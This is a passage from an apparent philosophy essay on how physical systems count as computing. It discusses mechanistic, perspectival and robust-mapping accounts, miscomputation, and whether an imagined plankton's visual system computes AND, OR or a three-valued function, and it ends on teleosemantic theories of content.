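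Requiring a function also limits how many systems count as computing. The weather and a rock in the sun have no function, so on this view they don't compute.

Functions also make miscomputation possible. Coelho Mollo's *Against Computational Perspectivalism* gives the example of a word processor that displays an *s* when he presses the *a* key. The software follows a rule, but the *s* is an error only because the software's function is to follow a different one.

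Mechanists require medium independence as well as a function, because stomachs, mousetraps and corkscrews have functions too, and mechanists don't want to count them as computing.

### Indifference to materials

Some jobs constrain materials more than others. Only diamond is hard enough to scratch sapphire, so anything with that job has to contain diamond. A corkscrew can be metal, wood or plastic, but it has to be rigid enough to pull a cork. According to Coelho Mollo, computing constrains materials least. It requires only that the vehicles have the right degrees of freedom, which are the dimensions along which they can vary. For digital computation, two distinguishable classes of state are enough, as long as the rule responds to the difference between them. They could be two voltage ranges, or the presence and absence of beer tins in some location.

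Fuentes clarifies the condition with a contrast from Piccinini. A mousetrap can be made from springs, a laser detector that drops a cage, or a hole covered with a cloth and some cheese, but it has to act on a mouse. A device that takes two values X and Y and returns X^Y can act on anything with enough distinguishable states.

The old-fashioned thermostat probably fails this condition, because its job is to respond to warmth in particular. Coelho Mollo finds it implausible that simple thermostats compute. But the verdict depends on whether we consider the whole device or one of its parts. A modern thermostat has a sensor that turns temperature into a voltage and a chip that compares the voltage with a setting. The chip computes by mechanists' standards, although the job of the whole device is still to respond to warmth. In the old thermostat, a single metal strip both senses the temperature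 and operates the switch, so no separate part has a medium-independent job.

Maley, in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, agrees that an account of computation without representation would be useful, since representation is so hard to explain, but he argues that the mechanistic account fails unless mechanists add semantic constraints. As Fuentes summarises the argument, if sensitivity to certain dimensions of variation is enough for computation, then a cylinder lock computes, because it responds only to the geometrical pattern of the key. If the rule must already be medium-independent, then brains may not compute, because neural processes don't appear to follow such rules.

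Locks are a difficult case for mechanists, who may do better to admit that the pins of a cylinder lock perform a very simple computation. The pins check the shape of a key in much the same way that part of a hotel's card lock checks a code. A mechanist could object that a lock's job is to hold a door shut, which requires a solid bolt, but a card lock has a bolt too. Accepting that the pins compute would mean counting a few more artefacts as computing systems, but no rocks, because rocks have no functions. Maley's point about brains is more serious, and it depends on whether neuroscientists can state the rules that neurons follow without mentioning ions or transmitters.

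### How could selection favour a computation?

Coelho Mollo raised a further puzzle in 2019, crediting it to a discussion with Nicholas Shea. Theories of function base a part's function on what it contributes, or on what its predecessors contributed. An ancestral neuron contributed to its organism because of its membrane, its chemistry and the cells around it. These contributions depend on materials, whereas computation is supposed to be independent of them. So the facts that give things functions seem to be the wrong kind to give anything the function of computing. If so, nothing computes under the mechanists' definition.

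Coelho Mollo rejects the implications of two ways mechanists could define the relevant function. If the function is just to transform physical quantities in a rule-like way, then thermometers compute, and so do cell membranes, which regularly turn one concentration of ions into another. Restricting the function to particular quantities, such as voltages in silicon, would mean that electronic, hydraulic and neural systems could never perform the same computation.

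For artefacts, he looks at what the designers intended. Designers typically start with a plan of logic gates, memory and connections that doesn't specify the material, and then choose materials that can carry it out. A device made of another material that carried out the same plan would make the same contribution, apart from differences in speed, size and energy use. The function therefore comes from the plan, which is medium-independent.

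Brains have no designer, so here Coelho Mollo relies on functionalism, the view that a state is cognitive because of its pattern of causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. If an animal's neurons were replaced with parts of another material that interacted in the same pattern and connected to the same eyes and muscles, the animal would behave as before, and the new parts would contribute as much to its survival and reproduction as the neurons did. Coelho Mollo infers that brains owe their functions to their causal topology, and that these functions are therefore medium-independent. A stomach's function is not, because any replacement would have to break down actual food.

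The replacement argument seems right, but it shouldn't need functionalism, which is a view about what makes a state a thought or a pain. A biologist can ask why selection favoured an organ in jellyfish without supposing that jellyfish think. The argument needs only the claim that ancestors with the same pattern of signals in another material would have done equally well. If that's right, the puzzle was never very deep, because a statement of an organ's function needn't mention its material, even though every contribution the organ makes depends on that material. For example, selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, not for pumping it with a particular muscle protein.

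Coelho Mollo's exception for speed and size probably deserves more attention than he gives it. A gazelle with water pipes for neurons might have the right causal topology, but it would process signals too slowly to escape a lion. A function can require a certain speed without requiring a particular material, so it can still be medium-independent. But very few materials could work as fast as brains must, so the medium independence of brains is rather theoretical.

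Fuentes rejects the solution for a different reason. He objects that it separates what a system computes from the mechanism that implements it. He thinks that abstract mechanisms are genuine mechanisms. Their components, such as logic gates, are shared by many physical systems, and two such mechanisms are of the same type if they have the same gates organised in the same way. This assumes that we can tell which gates a system contains, and Shagrir's three-level circuit makes that difficult.

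### The maximal task

Piccinini allows facts outside a component to affect what it computes, but only facts about its immediate surroundings. For a nervous system, these surroundings extend no further than the sensory receptors and muscle fibres. For the three-level circuit, they extend to the sensors that feed it and the arm it moves. Facts about the sensors and arm don't favour AND over OR, because the same voltages cause the same movements on either description.

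Piccinini answers that computing systems usually perform their "maximal task", the one that uses all their functionally distinct inputs and outputs. The circuit distinguishes three levels, so it computes the three-valued function. He points out that a system that did less than its maximal task would be needlessly costly and cumbersome to build.

Critics reply that engineers build such systems anyway. For example, the arithmetic logic unit in a computer's processor can carry out several operations and has extra inputs for selecting among them, so in many contexts it does less than it could. They add that evolution doesn't guarantee economical designs either.

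The arithmetic unit isn't a convincing example. The code that selects addition is an input, so the unit's maximal task is to take two numbers and a code and return the result of whichever operation the code selects. It always does this, including when the code selects addition. The point about evolution is more convincing. An animal could easily inherit a cell that distinguishes three concentrations of some chemical when only two of them affect how it lives. Piccinini's claim is also only about what systems *usually* do, so it gives a biologist a sensible first guess about the cell but doesn't establish that the guess is true.

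Piccinini can also appeal to the larger device. He assumes that a difference in voltage counts as a difference between digits for a component only if it also counts for the whole system. Tucker, in *Miscomputing Individualistically*, tests this assumption with a three-level component that feeds a two-level one. If Shagrir's circuit feeds a component that gives a high output only above 5 V, the pair gives a high output only when both of the circuit's inputs are above 5 V, so the pair is an AND gate. On Piccinini's assumption, the three-level circuit inside it is an AND gate too, because the middle level makes no difference to the whole. Tucker sees no reason why a whole device must respond to every difference its parts respond to. He thinks the circuit still computes over three levels, and one of the distinctions is lost at the two-level component.

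### Computing the wrong thing

Tucker thinks that what a system computes depends only on facts inside it, and his main argument is about miscomputation. If a calculator's battery breaks, the calculator malfunctions but doesn't miscompute, because it doesn't compute at all. To miscompute, it has to compute one function when it should be computing another. A theory of miscomputation therefore has to specify what a faulty device does compute.

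Teleological function alone can't determine what a device computes. Tucker imagines three devices of the same kind, all of which should produce at most 5 V for a certain input. One does so, one produces 9 V, and one is so badly damaged that it produces nothing. They all have the same function, so if function alone determined what they compute, they would compute the same thing.

He proposes that a device's internal organisation determines what it computes, while outside facts, such as its evolutionary history or its designer's intentions, determine what it should compute. A device miscomputes when the two don't match. For example, an engineer might intend a device to distinguish three voltage ranges but build one that distinguishes only two.

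Piccinini replied in comments on the draft that function plays a less direct role than this suggests. Function determines how to group the voltages, and the device's behaviour under that grouping determines what it actually computes. So the 9 V device computes something different from the working one. He also asked how Tucker could choose among the indefinitely many possible groupings without relying on function.

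Tucker answered that his theory is Piccinini's without the teleology. On his account, the system's internal organisation determines which voltages are grouped as the same digit, because voltages count as different digits only if the system responds to them differently. He also objected that too many things count as computations under Piccinini's proposal. Suppose that voltages up to 5 V are 0 and higher ones are 1, and that a fault has left a device's output stuck at 3 V. The device receives 3 V and 7 V (0, 1) and produces 3 V three times (0, 0, 0). Under Piccinini's proposal this is a computation, even though the inputs had no effect on the outputs.

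Piccinini could fix this by requiring the outputs to depend on the inputs. Tucker expects such repairs and says they still have to compete with a simpler theory. But his theory is simple partly because his examples come with tidy voltage ranges. If he ignores the small variations within each range because the gate isn't supposed to respond to them, he is relying on function after all. In the published version, *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018), Tucker still maintains that approaches like Piccinini's struggle to say what malfunctioning systems compute.

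Miłkowski also commented on the draft, and objected to keeping computation narrow at all. He thinks whether a gate is an AND gate or an OR gate can depend on its neighbours in the chip. For instance, reading it as OR might let us combine it with a nearby NOT gate in a way that makes sense of the whole circuit. Tucker replied that AND and OR are two notations for the same computation in this case. He added that a gate's neighbours may help us find out what it computes, but they don't determine what it computes.

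None of the three appeals to content, and Tucker argues that content would only add complexity. Tigers make his hair stand on end and cause him to believe that tigers are coming, but only the belief represents tigers. He attributes this to the belief's functional role inside him. If so, a theory of content needs functional organisation anyway, and Tucker thinks that organisation is enough to individuate computations without content.

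### Doing without teleological function

Dewhurst drops teleological function. He doubts its scientific credentials and thinks that causal roles are more useful to neuroscientists. On his view, which adapts an idea of Carl Craver's, a system computes if its physical structure lets us interpret it as computing from some explanatory perspective. The structure still limits the interpretations. If a chip responds to 2.5 V exactly as it responds to 0 V, we can't count 2.5 V and 5 V as the same digit. But Dewhurst accepts that nearly every physical system will compute something.

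Dewhurst also suspects that Piccinini's theory is circular. To work out what a mechanism contributes to survival, we need to know what it does, but Piccinini thinks we can't identify the mechanism until we know its function. This looks like a problem about discovery, and a rough idea of what an organ does is often enough to get started. Dewhurst allows that this might work for hearts but thinks it is harder for computation, because a system's surface behaviour doesn't show whether it computes.

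Coelho Mollo replies by distinguishing thin perspectives from thick ones. A thin perspective requires only somebody's interest. For example, he can treat his lamp as computing the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because he wants to illustrate a distinction. If interest is enough, we could say that a system correctly computes one function and, just as legitimately, that it miscomputes any number of others.

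A thick perspective includes the theories, methods and standards of a scientific community. Coelho Mollo builds one partly from Paul Schweizer's criteria. A computational description has to add to our knowledge, apply to a fairly versatile and reliable system, and let us change what the system computes by intervening on its states. The lamp fails because it isn't versatile, and digestion fails because we learn nothing new by describing it as computation. Thick perspectives also allow for error. If neuroscientists establish that the function of part of the visual system is to extract contours from shadows, then an animal in which that part computes something else is miscomputing.

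Coelho Mollo concedes that a sufficiently thick perspective can limit which systems count as computing and allow for miscomputation, but he concludes that perspectival views either collapse into non-perspectival ones or give an implausible account of computation. His concession suggests that teleological function mainly adds objectivity. Objectivity matters in the insect's case because its neurons were working long before there were neuroscientists to take a perspective on them. Dewhurst can say that the neurons could already be interpreted as computing, but on his view so could almost everything else. It is also doubtful that thick perspectives can do without teleological function, since Coelho Mollo's own example allows evidence about selection to help establish what the visual system is for.

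### The robust mapping account

Piccinini has since helped develop a definition of physical computation that doesn't mention teleological function. He and Anderson set it out in their 2024 book *The Physical Signature of Computation*, where they defend the robust mapping account. Kersten (2026) reviews the book and explains its criteria in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*.

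- Some of the system's physical states must map onto the states, inputs or outputs of a formal computation, and its lawful physical behaviour must generate the steps of that computation.
- Every step of the formal computation must correspond to at least one lawful physical change.
- Each physical state must carry as much information as the formal state it maps to, which is the test that the warming rock failed.
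- An agent must be able to use the system for a computational purpose.

A description is weak if it meets only the first two criteria, robust if it also meets the information criterion, and strong if it meets the usability criterion as well, as in ordinary digital computers. Kersten at one point lists usability as a minimum requirement for a physical computing system, but the final definition he reports omits it.

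The information criterion, rather than function, now excludes rocks. It is harder to see how the criterion could replace function in explaining miscomputation, which Anderson and Piccinini also aim to explain. A faulty calculator might perfectly meet the first three criteria for the wrong mathematical function, and the mapping alone wouldn't make that function wrong. Anderson and Piccinini bring teleological function back when they discuss minds, because they think neural computation explains cognition only in combination with it. They consider the new account compatible with the mechanistic one, but Kersten asks whether the mechanistic account is now obsolete. He also notes that the book contains little about how neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use computational models.

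The information criterion also seems to determine how to read the three-level circuit. If we read the circuit as AND, then 1–2 V and 3–4 V both count as 0. But the output is 1–2 V only when both inputs are 1–2 V, and therefore both 0, whereas an AND gate can also output 0 when one input is 1. So the voltage carries more information than the label, and the AND reading fails. The OR reading fails too, because the output is 5–6 V only when both inputs are 1, whereas an OR gate can also output 1 when one input is 0. The three-valued reading passes. Piccinini gave the same answer before, but it no longer relies on a claim about what computing systems usually do.

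The verdict holds only if the three levels are the right physical states to start from. If an ordinary AND gate's low output were very slightly lower when both inputs were low, the same reasoning would disqualify it from computing AND. The criterion also doesn't resolve the problem of swapped labels, because exchanging 0 and 1 doesn't change the amount of information. If an animal's muscles respond to the middle level exactly as they do to the low one, the animal will behave as if it contained an AND gate, whatever the criterion implies about the circuit. To explain why the muscles respond this way, a biologist would have to find out what the movements achieve.

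## Fixing a computation by its role in the environment

Piccinini determines what an animal's neurons compute by considering nothing beyond its sense organs and muscles. In 2021 Nir Fresco proposed that things in the animal's surroundings, such as seeds, can themselves be the inputs and outputs of a computation. He called this long-arm individuation, and Piccinini's approach short-arm. A short-arm account can still be wide, meaning that the surroundings may affect what a system computes even if all its inputs and outputs are inside it.

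Fresco's main example is an imagined brain circuit in rodents that receives two signals. One is a hormone, orexin, which rises when blood sugar is low, and the other comes from the visual system when it detects something that looks edible. If the circuit's output is strong enough, the animal goes looking for food. Fresco suggests that a hopping mouse gains more energy than it uses only if it forages when it is hungry and can also see food, so its circuit probably computes AND. A golden hamster hoards food in its cheek pouches, so either hunger or the sight of food is enough to make it forage, and its circuit would compute OR.

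It isn't clear that we need the environment to fix the computation in this example. If the same two signals make the hamster go out to forage while the mouse stays where it is, the two animals must differ internally, either in the circuit or in the threshold its output has to reach. Piccinini could cite that difference without mentioning seeds. Fresco replies that selection favoured the circuit for responding to seeds, not to light from things that look like seeds. That may be true, but it concerns what the inputs are, not whether the animal combines them by AND or by OR.

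Fresco also adapted Shagrir's three-level circuit to a howler monkey, which can stay out of a tree, climb partway for leaves or climb to the canopy for fruit. Both climbs count as foraging, so he favoured reading the circuit as OR. But to match the circuit's table, a monkey that isn't hungry would have to climb halfway up a tree whose fruit is mostly at the top. He admitted that this was implausible and offered the example only as a partial reply to Shagrir.

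### Looking outside only when necessary

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) develop the proposal in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, using the distinctions between narrow and wide and between proximal and distal. They apply both to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Outside the body, its trigger could be a large visible object or, more distally, a bear. Its effects there include running and, more distally, escaping from the bear.

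Their rule for finding out what a system computes is to start with facts inside the system and its most proximal functions. If several candidate computations remain, one looks at the immediate surroundings, and then at more distal functions, stopping as soon as only one candidate is left.

Fresco and colleagues give two reasons for this order. Selected mechanisms generally have a series of functions, and some computing systems aren't indeterminate. The majority device from earlier, for instance, computes majority whatever surrounds it. These reasons show that one needn't always look outside the system, but not that facts inside it should take priority when outside facts are also available. In a footnote, they allow that someone might give wide functions priority instead.

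The order also makes it harder to justify appealing to the environment. The three-valued function already gives a definite description of the three-level circuit without mentioning anything outside it, so someone who accepts Piccinini's maximal task will stop there. Fresco and colleagues agree that the circuit could be said to compute the three-valued function, but they think there is more reason to attribute AND or OR when explaining a particular behaviour.

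### The plankton

The argument uses an imaginary self-propelled plankton based on the arrow worm. It has two light receptors, each of which distinguishes no light, dim light and bright light. The suggested ranges, in micromoles of photons per square metre per second, are under 50 for no light, 300 to 800 for dim light and over 1,000 for bright light. The animal's visual and motor system turns each pair of readings into one of three movements.

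| | Second receptor: none | Second receptor: dim | Second receptor: bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| First receptor: none | drifts | sideways | sideways |
| First receptor: dim | sideways | sideways | sideways |
| First receptor: bright | sideways | sideways | upward |

This is Shagrir's circuit with light replacing the input voltages and movement replacing the output. The system computes AND if "none" and "dim" both count as 0, as do drifting and moving sideways. It computes OR if "dim" and "bright" both count as 1, as do moving sideways and moving upward.

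Fresco and colleagues describe the animal in two situations. In one, its food is near the surface. It swims up only when both receptors register bright light, and otherwise it drifts or moves sideways in random exploration. Here, they say, the system computes AND. In the other, the animal is surrounded by members of its species competing with it for food. Any light makes it move away, sideways or upward, so the system computes OR. Piccinini can't distinguish the two situations, because the receptors and fins do exactly the same thing in both.

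### What the movements are worth

This works only if something makes drifting and moving sideways count as the same movement in one situation and as different movements in the other. Fresco and colleagues do not say what that something is. They assume there is some natural way to sort an animal's changes of position into movements, and note that it might or might not depend on function.

One way to fill the gap is to sort movements by how much they benefit the animal. This method is not from Fresco and colleagues, and the table below illustrates it with invented figures. Each figure is the average benefit to the animal when it makes that movement, in arbitrary units of survival and reproduction.

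| Movement | While feeding | While dispersing | Half its time on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Upward | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Movements with equal payoffs go into the same class. Two levels of light at one receptor go into the same class if replacing one with the other never changes the class of the resulting movement, whatever the other receptor registers.

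While the animal is feeding, drifting and moving sideways are both worth 0. Replacing "none" with "dim" at one receptor can at most turn drifting into moving sideways, which doesn't change the payoff, so "none" and "dim" are grouped together. Replacing "dim" with "bright" can turn moving sideways into moving upward, which does change the payoff, so "bright" forms its own group. Under this grouping, the computation is AND. While the animal is dispersing, the same reasoning groups "dim" with "bright" and separates "none", so the computation is OR.

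So payoffs can settle the grouping without anyone saying what the light represents, but they don't settle the labels. Fresco and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that we can still swap 0 and 1 once the groups are fixed. The problem is slightly worse for the plankton than for the circuit, because the plankton's inputs and outputs are different kinds of thing, and nothing requires us to relabel them together. The feeding animal swims up only when both receptors register bright light. If we swap only the labels of the light levels, it computes NOR, which gives 1 when neither input is 1. If we swap only the labels of the movements, it computes NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. If we swap both, it computes OR.

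The grouping is also fragile, because it gives AND only if drifting and moving sideways are worth exactly the same to a feeding animal, and they almost certainly aren't. Swimming uses energy, and Fresco and colleagues describe moving sideways as a way of exploring, which presumably finds food more often than drifting does. If moving sideways is worth 0.1 instead of 0, all three movements have different values, no two light levels are grouped together, and the system computes the three-valued function again.

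A defender could say that small differences don't count. This needn't be arbitrary, because chance can outweigh a slight advantage in a small population, so selection doesn't act on it. But then what an animal computes depends on how many others there are. The system would compute AND in a small population where the 0.1 made no difference to selection, while a physically identical animal would compute the three-valued function in a population large enough for the 0.1 to matter.

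The last column of the table raises a different problem. The same animal feeds at some times and disperses at others, and selection acts on its whole life. If it spends half its time on each activity, all three movements have different payoffs even with the original figures. An animal that distinguished only bright light from everything else would feed well but wouldn't disperse in dim light, while one that distinguished only darkness from everything else would disperse well but feed poorly. The system succeeds because it distinguishes all three light levels, as Piccinini would have said.

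Fresco and colleagues could answer that we are trying to explain feeding or dispersal, not the animal's whole life, and that for each of these we need only one of the binary functions. This seems right about explanation, but it makes their view more like Curtis-Trudel's, on which what a system computes is relative to how we regard it. They add that the relevant situations are real features of the animal's life, not the scientist's inventions.

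The choice of function also affects what counts as an error. Suppose a damaged animal drifts when both receptors register dim light, whereas a healthy one would move sideways. The damaged animal's system has miscomputed if it should be computing OR or the three-valued function, but not if it should be computing AND, since both movements then count as 0. A biologist who saw a feeding animal behave like this would probably say something was wrong with its visual system, even if the mistake did it no harm at that moment.

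### Consumers inside the animal

Jack Copeland suggested to Fresco and colleagues that biologists might not need to look outside the animal to identify the computation. The visual system's output normally goes to a consumer, a downstream part that uses it. A consumer that responds only to the signal for upward movement treats the other two signals alike, so it uses the system as an AND gate. One that responds to the signals for both sideways and upward movement uses it as an OR gate. The consumer's threshold therefore fixes the computation, regardless of the animal's food and competitors.

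Fresco and colleagues accept this, as their order of recourse requires. They don't regard a system as indeterminate when two consumers use different functions at the same time, because they take it to be working as two gates at once. Tucker would disagree about the single consumer, because he would say the visual system still computes over all three levels. The disagreement is about whether a system's computation includes differences that nothing downstream uses.

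Consumers may themselves be indeterminate, and Fresco and colleagues think it is then unclear whether we can avoid looking at the environment. Their example is a consumer that could be computing either XOR or equivalence. This isn't the best example, because XOR and equivalence differ only in their labels. The consumer would treat the same signals alike either way, so it would still determine how to group the visual system's outputs. A consumer with three levels of its own would be a real difficulty, because we would need to know which of its levels belong together before using it to group anything else. We could look for a further consumer, but the chain of consumers has to end, and in an animal it ends in movement.

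### Computing without any physical change

Suppose that the animal has only the consumer that uses AND, and that half the population ends up on another continent and thrives there. In the new environment, the consumer still helps the animals survive, but it no longer uses the visual system's output. Fresco and colleagues say that the visual system computes AND in the animals that stayed behind and computes nothing in the ones that moved, although the visual system itself hasn't changed. In the animals that moved, it still has the function of computing AND because of its history, but it isn't performing that function. If this continues long enough, it may lose the function too.

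In a reverse case, which Fresco and colleagues credit to Shagrir, an animal has evolved only the consumer that uses AND. An exact physical copy of the consumer that uses OR then forms in it by chance. The animal is now physically identical to one that evolved both consumers, but selection has never favoured the new consumer, so the visual system doesn't have the function of computing OR. Fresco and colleagues accept that the system computes only AND in this animal, whereas it has the function of computing both in the other. They add that the system could acquire the second function during the animal's life if the new consumer regularly used its output in a way that helped the animal. This depends on a theory of function that doesn't require inheritance, such as some of those that cover learning.

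The two cases show that a system computes AND only if it has the function of doing so and something is using it that way. The migrants' visual systems fail the second condition, and the duplicate consumer's use of OR fails the first. Fresco and colleagues state this as the contextual computation thesis, that "there is no actual computation, in itself, outside of a functional context". That context doesn't include everything in the surroundings. The surface water temperature, for example, makes no difference to what the plankton computes.

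The thesis has some odd consequences. If a computer finishes a long calculation and nothing ever reads the result, it seems to be in the same position as the migrants' visual systems, so it hasn't computed the result. An engineer would say that it had computed the result and that the computing time was wasted. Neuroscientists would also have to accept that two neurons could receive the same signals and respond in the same way, for the same physical reasons, although only one was computing, and that they couldn't discover this by recording from the neurons themselves.

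A more serious difficulty with the thesis concerns how the function arose. Fresco and colleagues explain that some ancestral visual systems computed AND and OR while others didn't, that the ones that did helped their owners find food and avoid competitors, and that inheritance then preserved them. But before selection acted, no visual system had the function of computing anything, so according to the thesis none was computing. Selection can't have favoured them for something they weren't yet doing. Hearts don't have this problem, because a heart can pump before pumping becomes its function.

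Fresco and colleagues can answer this, because they say that a system can physically *support* a computation without performing it, as the plankton's visual system supports OR before any consumer uses it. Selection could then have favoured ancestral systems for supporting AND. But in that case, supporting AND explains both the animal's behaviour and its ancestors' success, and whether a system supports AND depends only on how it works and how we group its states. We call this "computing" only when the system also has the right history and the right consumer.

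This makes the thesis more plausible as an account of what a system *should* compute than of what it does compute, which is roughly how Tucker divides the subject. Read that way, its consequences are much easier to accept. The migrants' visual systems still compute what they always did, and the duplicate consumer does use an OR gate, but nothing has gone wrong if the first is ignored or the second fails.

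### Are there distal functions?

The proposal also depends on the claim that a trait's more distal effects can be functions. Fagerberg and Justin Garson reject this claim in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*. They argue that a trait's only function is its most proximal selected effect, and that any effects further along are benefits of performing that function. Their test is whether the trait produces an effect by doing something else. The heart circulates blood by pumping, but it doesn't pump by doing anything else, so pumping is its function. Circulating the blood is the function of the whole circulatory system.

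The first of their three arguments is that different parts of a body are supposed to do different things. The heart, the liver and the lungs help to keep us alive, so if distal effects were functions, all three organs would have the same function. But this shows only that they would have one function in common. Each could still have others of its own, such as circulating blood in the case of the heart.

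Their second argument builds on work by David Buller. When a car breaks down, every part of the engine is failing to make the car go, but replacing them all would waste money. Neander similarly noted that when an animal can't conceive because its fallopian tubes are blocked, biologists don't say that its ovaries are malfunctioning. The third argument extends this to disease. If an animal never finds a mate, its heart fails to contribute to reproduction, but nobody would call the heart diseased.

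These two arguments are more persuasive, but they are about *malfunction*. Neander thought that all the effects in the chain were functions, and that we should use the most proximal one to decide whether a part is faulty. Fagerberg and Garson find this unnecessarily complicated, but it fits the plankton rather well. If the animal swims up to the surface and there is no food, its visual system hasn't gone wrong. Fresco and colleagues agree, because for them computing AND is the system's proximal function, which it has because of its distal function, finding food. The system miscomputes if it sends the animal upward in total darkness.

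Fresco and colleagues reply to an earlier, 2019 version of Garson's view. They point out that biologists routinely ascribe functions at every distance, and that Garson admits he is proposing a change. They also say that some functions can be more important than others without being the only ones, and that the function that determines what a system computes needn't be the most important. Finally, they argue that a function should help explain why a trait exists, and that proximal effects don't explain much by themselves. To understand why animals have a pancreas, we need to know that it secretes insulin and also that insulin regulates blood sugar.

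The point about explanation is particularly awkward for Garson, who uses zebras to show how functions explain traits. According to the leading theory, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. But stripes do this by reflecting light in a certain pattern, so deterring flies isn't their most proximal effect.

In response to cases like this, Fagerberg and Garson argue that a physiologist who says a motor neuron's function is to contract a muscle is using shorthand. On their view, the neuron's function is to release the chemical acetylcholine when something activates it, and one benefit of this is that the muscle contracts. They agree that we have to mention the contraction to explain why the neuron has this function. So they accept that distal effects explain functions, but deny that these effects are functions themselves.

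If so, Fresco and colleagues may not need to win this argument. They could say that the plankton's visual system has the proximal function of computing AND *because* computing AND helps the animal find food, whether or not finding food is itself a function. Garson could accept that form of explanation and still reject the result. He and Fagerberg think that many traits have response functions, which are functions of doing something in response to a particular input. The obvious response function for the visual system is to produce each of the three movements in response to the appropriate light, which is the three-valued function. To get AND instead, Fresco and colleagues would have to show that the difference between drifting and moving sideways did not affect selection, and the payoffs make that doubtful.

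Fresco and colleagues themselves think Garson's theory is incompatible with theirs, because they place four requirements on a theory of function. Three are the usual ones: it should exclude accidental benefits, allow for malfunction and help to explain why the item exists. The fourth, that there must be both proximal and distal functions, comes from their own proposal, so it can't count as independent evidence against Garson. They expect some version of the selected-effects theory to meet all four requirements, but they leave the choice of version to future work. They also point out that others need the fourth requirement too. Anyone who holds that content determines what a system computes, and that function determines content, must distinguish the proximal function of computing from the more distal functions that give the system's states their content.

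## Whether such functions already amount to content

If an animal's success in finding food determines what its visual system computes, that success may also determine what the system's states represent. Teleosemantic theories hold that content depends on teleological functions. In Ruth Millikan's well-known version, a state's content is the condition that had to hold for the system that uses the state, its "consumer", to succeed in the way that led selection to favour that system. For example, when a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped ancestral beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger.

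The same reasoning applies to the imaginary plankton. The signal to swim up helped the plankton's ancestors feed only when there was food near the surface, so the signal means that there is food near the surface. But Fresco and colleagues use the same fact about food to show that the visual system computes AND, so they seem to have determined the computation by content, though they call it function.

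Shagrir's version of the semantic view makes the objection stronger. He groups voltages by which of them share a content, whatever that content is. Sorting the plankton's movements by payoff puts "none" and "dim" into one group, because a feeding animal gains nothing from telling them apart. A teleosemanticist could say, for the same reason, that the two levels share a content. Both methods start from the same facts about the animal's past and arrive at the same groups.

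### Hearts, signals and cues

Fresco and colleagues reply that functions alone don't produce representations, since hearts, wings and legs have functions but represent nothing. Most teleosemantic theories therefore add a condition, such as a sender and a receiver, a constancy mechanism, or the ability to track one thing by several cues. None of these is needed for a function to determine which computation a system performs.

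The heart shows that having a function isn't enough for content, but its case is quite different from the plankton's. Selection can favour a heart for pumping regardless of what happens outside the body, but it can favour a system for responding differently to different levels of light only if something important to the animal varies with the light. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding food gains a feeding animal 10 units and swimming up uses 1. When both receptors register bright light, there is a 60 per cent chance of food near the surface, so swimming up gains the animal 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 units on average. Otherwise the chance is 5 per cent, and the average is 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5. The animal therefore does best if it swims up only when both receptors register bright light. If the chance were 60 per cent in any light, an animal that always swam up would do better than one that computed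 AND.

If the plankton's visual system has the function of computing AND because this helps it find food, the light must carry information about food. A heart's function doesn't require anything to carry information. But carrying information isn't enough for content, since a rock's temperature carries information about the sun without representing it. Whether the visual system's function amounts to content therefore depends on the further conditions.

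The first is a sender and a receiver. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, notes that such pairs are everywhere if a sender is anything that produces a state to which something else reacts. Teleosemantic theories therefore require the sender to have the function of producing a signal when certain conditions hold, and the receiver to have the function of acting in a certain way when the signal arrives. The plankton with its consumer meets this requirement, because selection favoured both the visual system and the consumer for what they do together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan doesn't seem to require consumers to be cognitive systems, and in a frog the consumer may simply be the system that catches prey.

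The plankton also passes a simpler test from *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021), which reduces teleosemantics to two requirements. A state has the content p if the past success of such states sets a norm that it should occur only if p, and if every other state in the same family has a different condition under that norm. The second requirement excludes things like oxygen, which the animal needs whichever signal it sends. The feeding plankton should send the upward signal only if there is food near the surface, and withhold it only if there isn't, because swimming uses energy. Sending the signal and withholding it therefore have different conditions.

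Fresco and colleagues can't easily avoid this result. They hold that the visual system computes the logical function AND only when a consumer with the right history uses it that way, so their requirements for computing already include most of what Millikan requires for content.

The second condition is a constancy mechanism, which Peter Schulte requires in addition to the function of tracking something in the environment. Such a mechanism keeps a perceptual state steady while sensory stimulation changes. For example, a friend who walks away doesn't seem to shrink, although the image on the retina does. The plankton has no such mechanism, so if a cloud passes over the sun, "bright" becomes "dim" even though the food hasn't moved. Evolution could add a correction for clouds without changing the rest of the system. On Schulte's theory, the animal might then begin to represent, although its visual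 system would still combine the corrected readings by AND.

Kim Sterelny requires a representational system to track the same distant thing through different kinds of cue. The plankton fails this condition as well, because its two receptors detect the same kind of cue. When the system computes AND, the receptors also can't substitute for each other, since losing either one stops the upward signal.

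Fred Dretske had a good reason for requiring something similar. Some bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which guide them down into oxygen-free mud. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is misrepresentation only if the magnets are supposed to indicate oxygen-free mud, rather than the direction of the local magnetic field, which they indicated correctly. Adding a detector for light would leave the content ambiguous, because the bacterium's state could then mean "magnetic north or reduced light". In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature must be able to learn indefinitely many new ways of detecting the same thing before its states definitely represent that thing. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature ends up with a finite list of cues. The requirement also seems to exclude innate perceptual systems, and Dretske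 later gave it up as a condition for having content at all.

The plankton therefore represents food on Millikan's theory but nothing on Schulte's or Sterelny's. Fresco and colleagues are right that function doesn't guarantee content. But whether their main example involves content depends on which theory of representation is true, and Fresco has elsewhere counted this kind of dependence as a drawback of the semantic view.

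### Computing correctly and representing correctly

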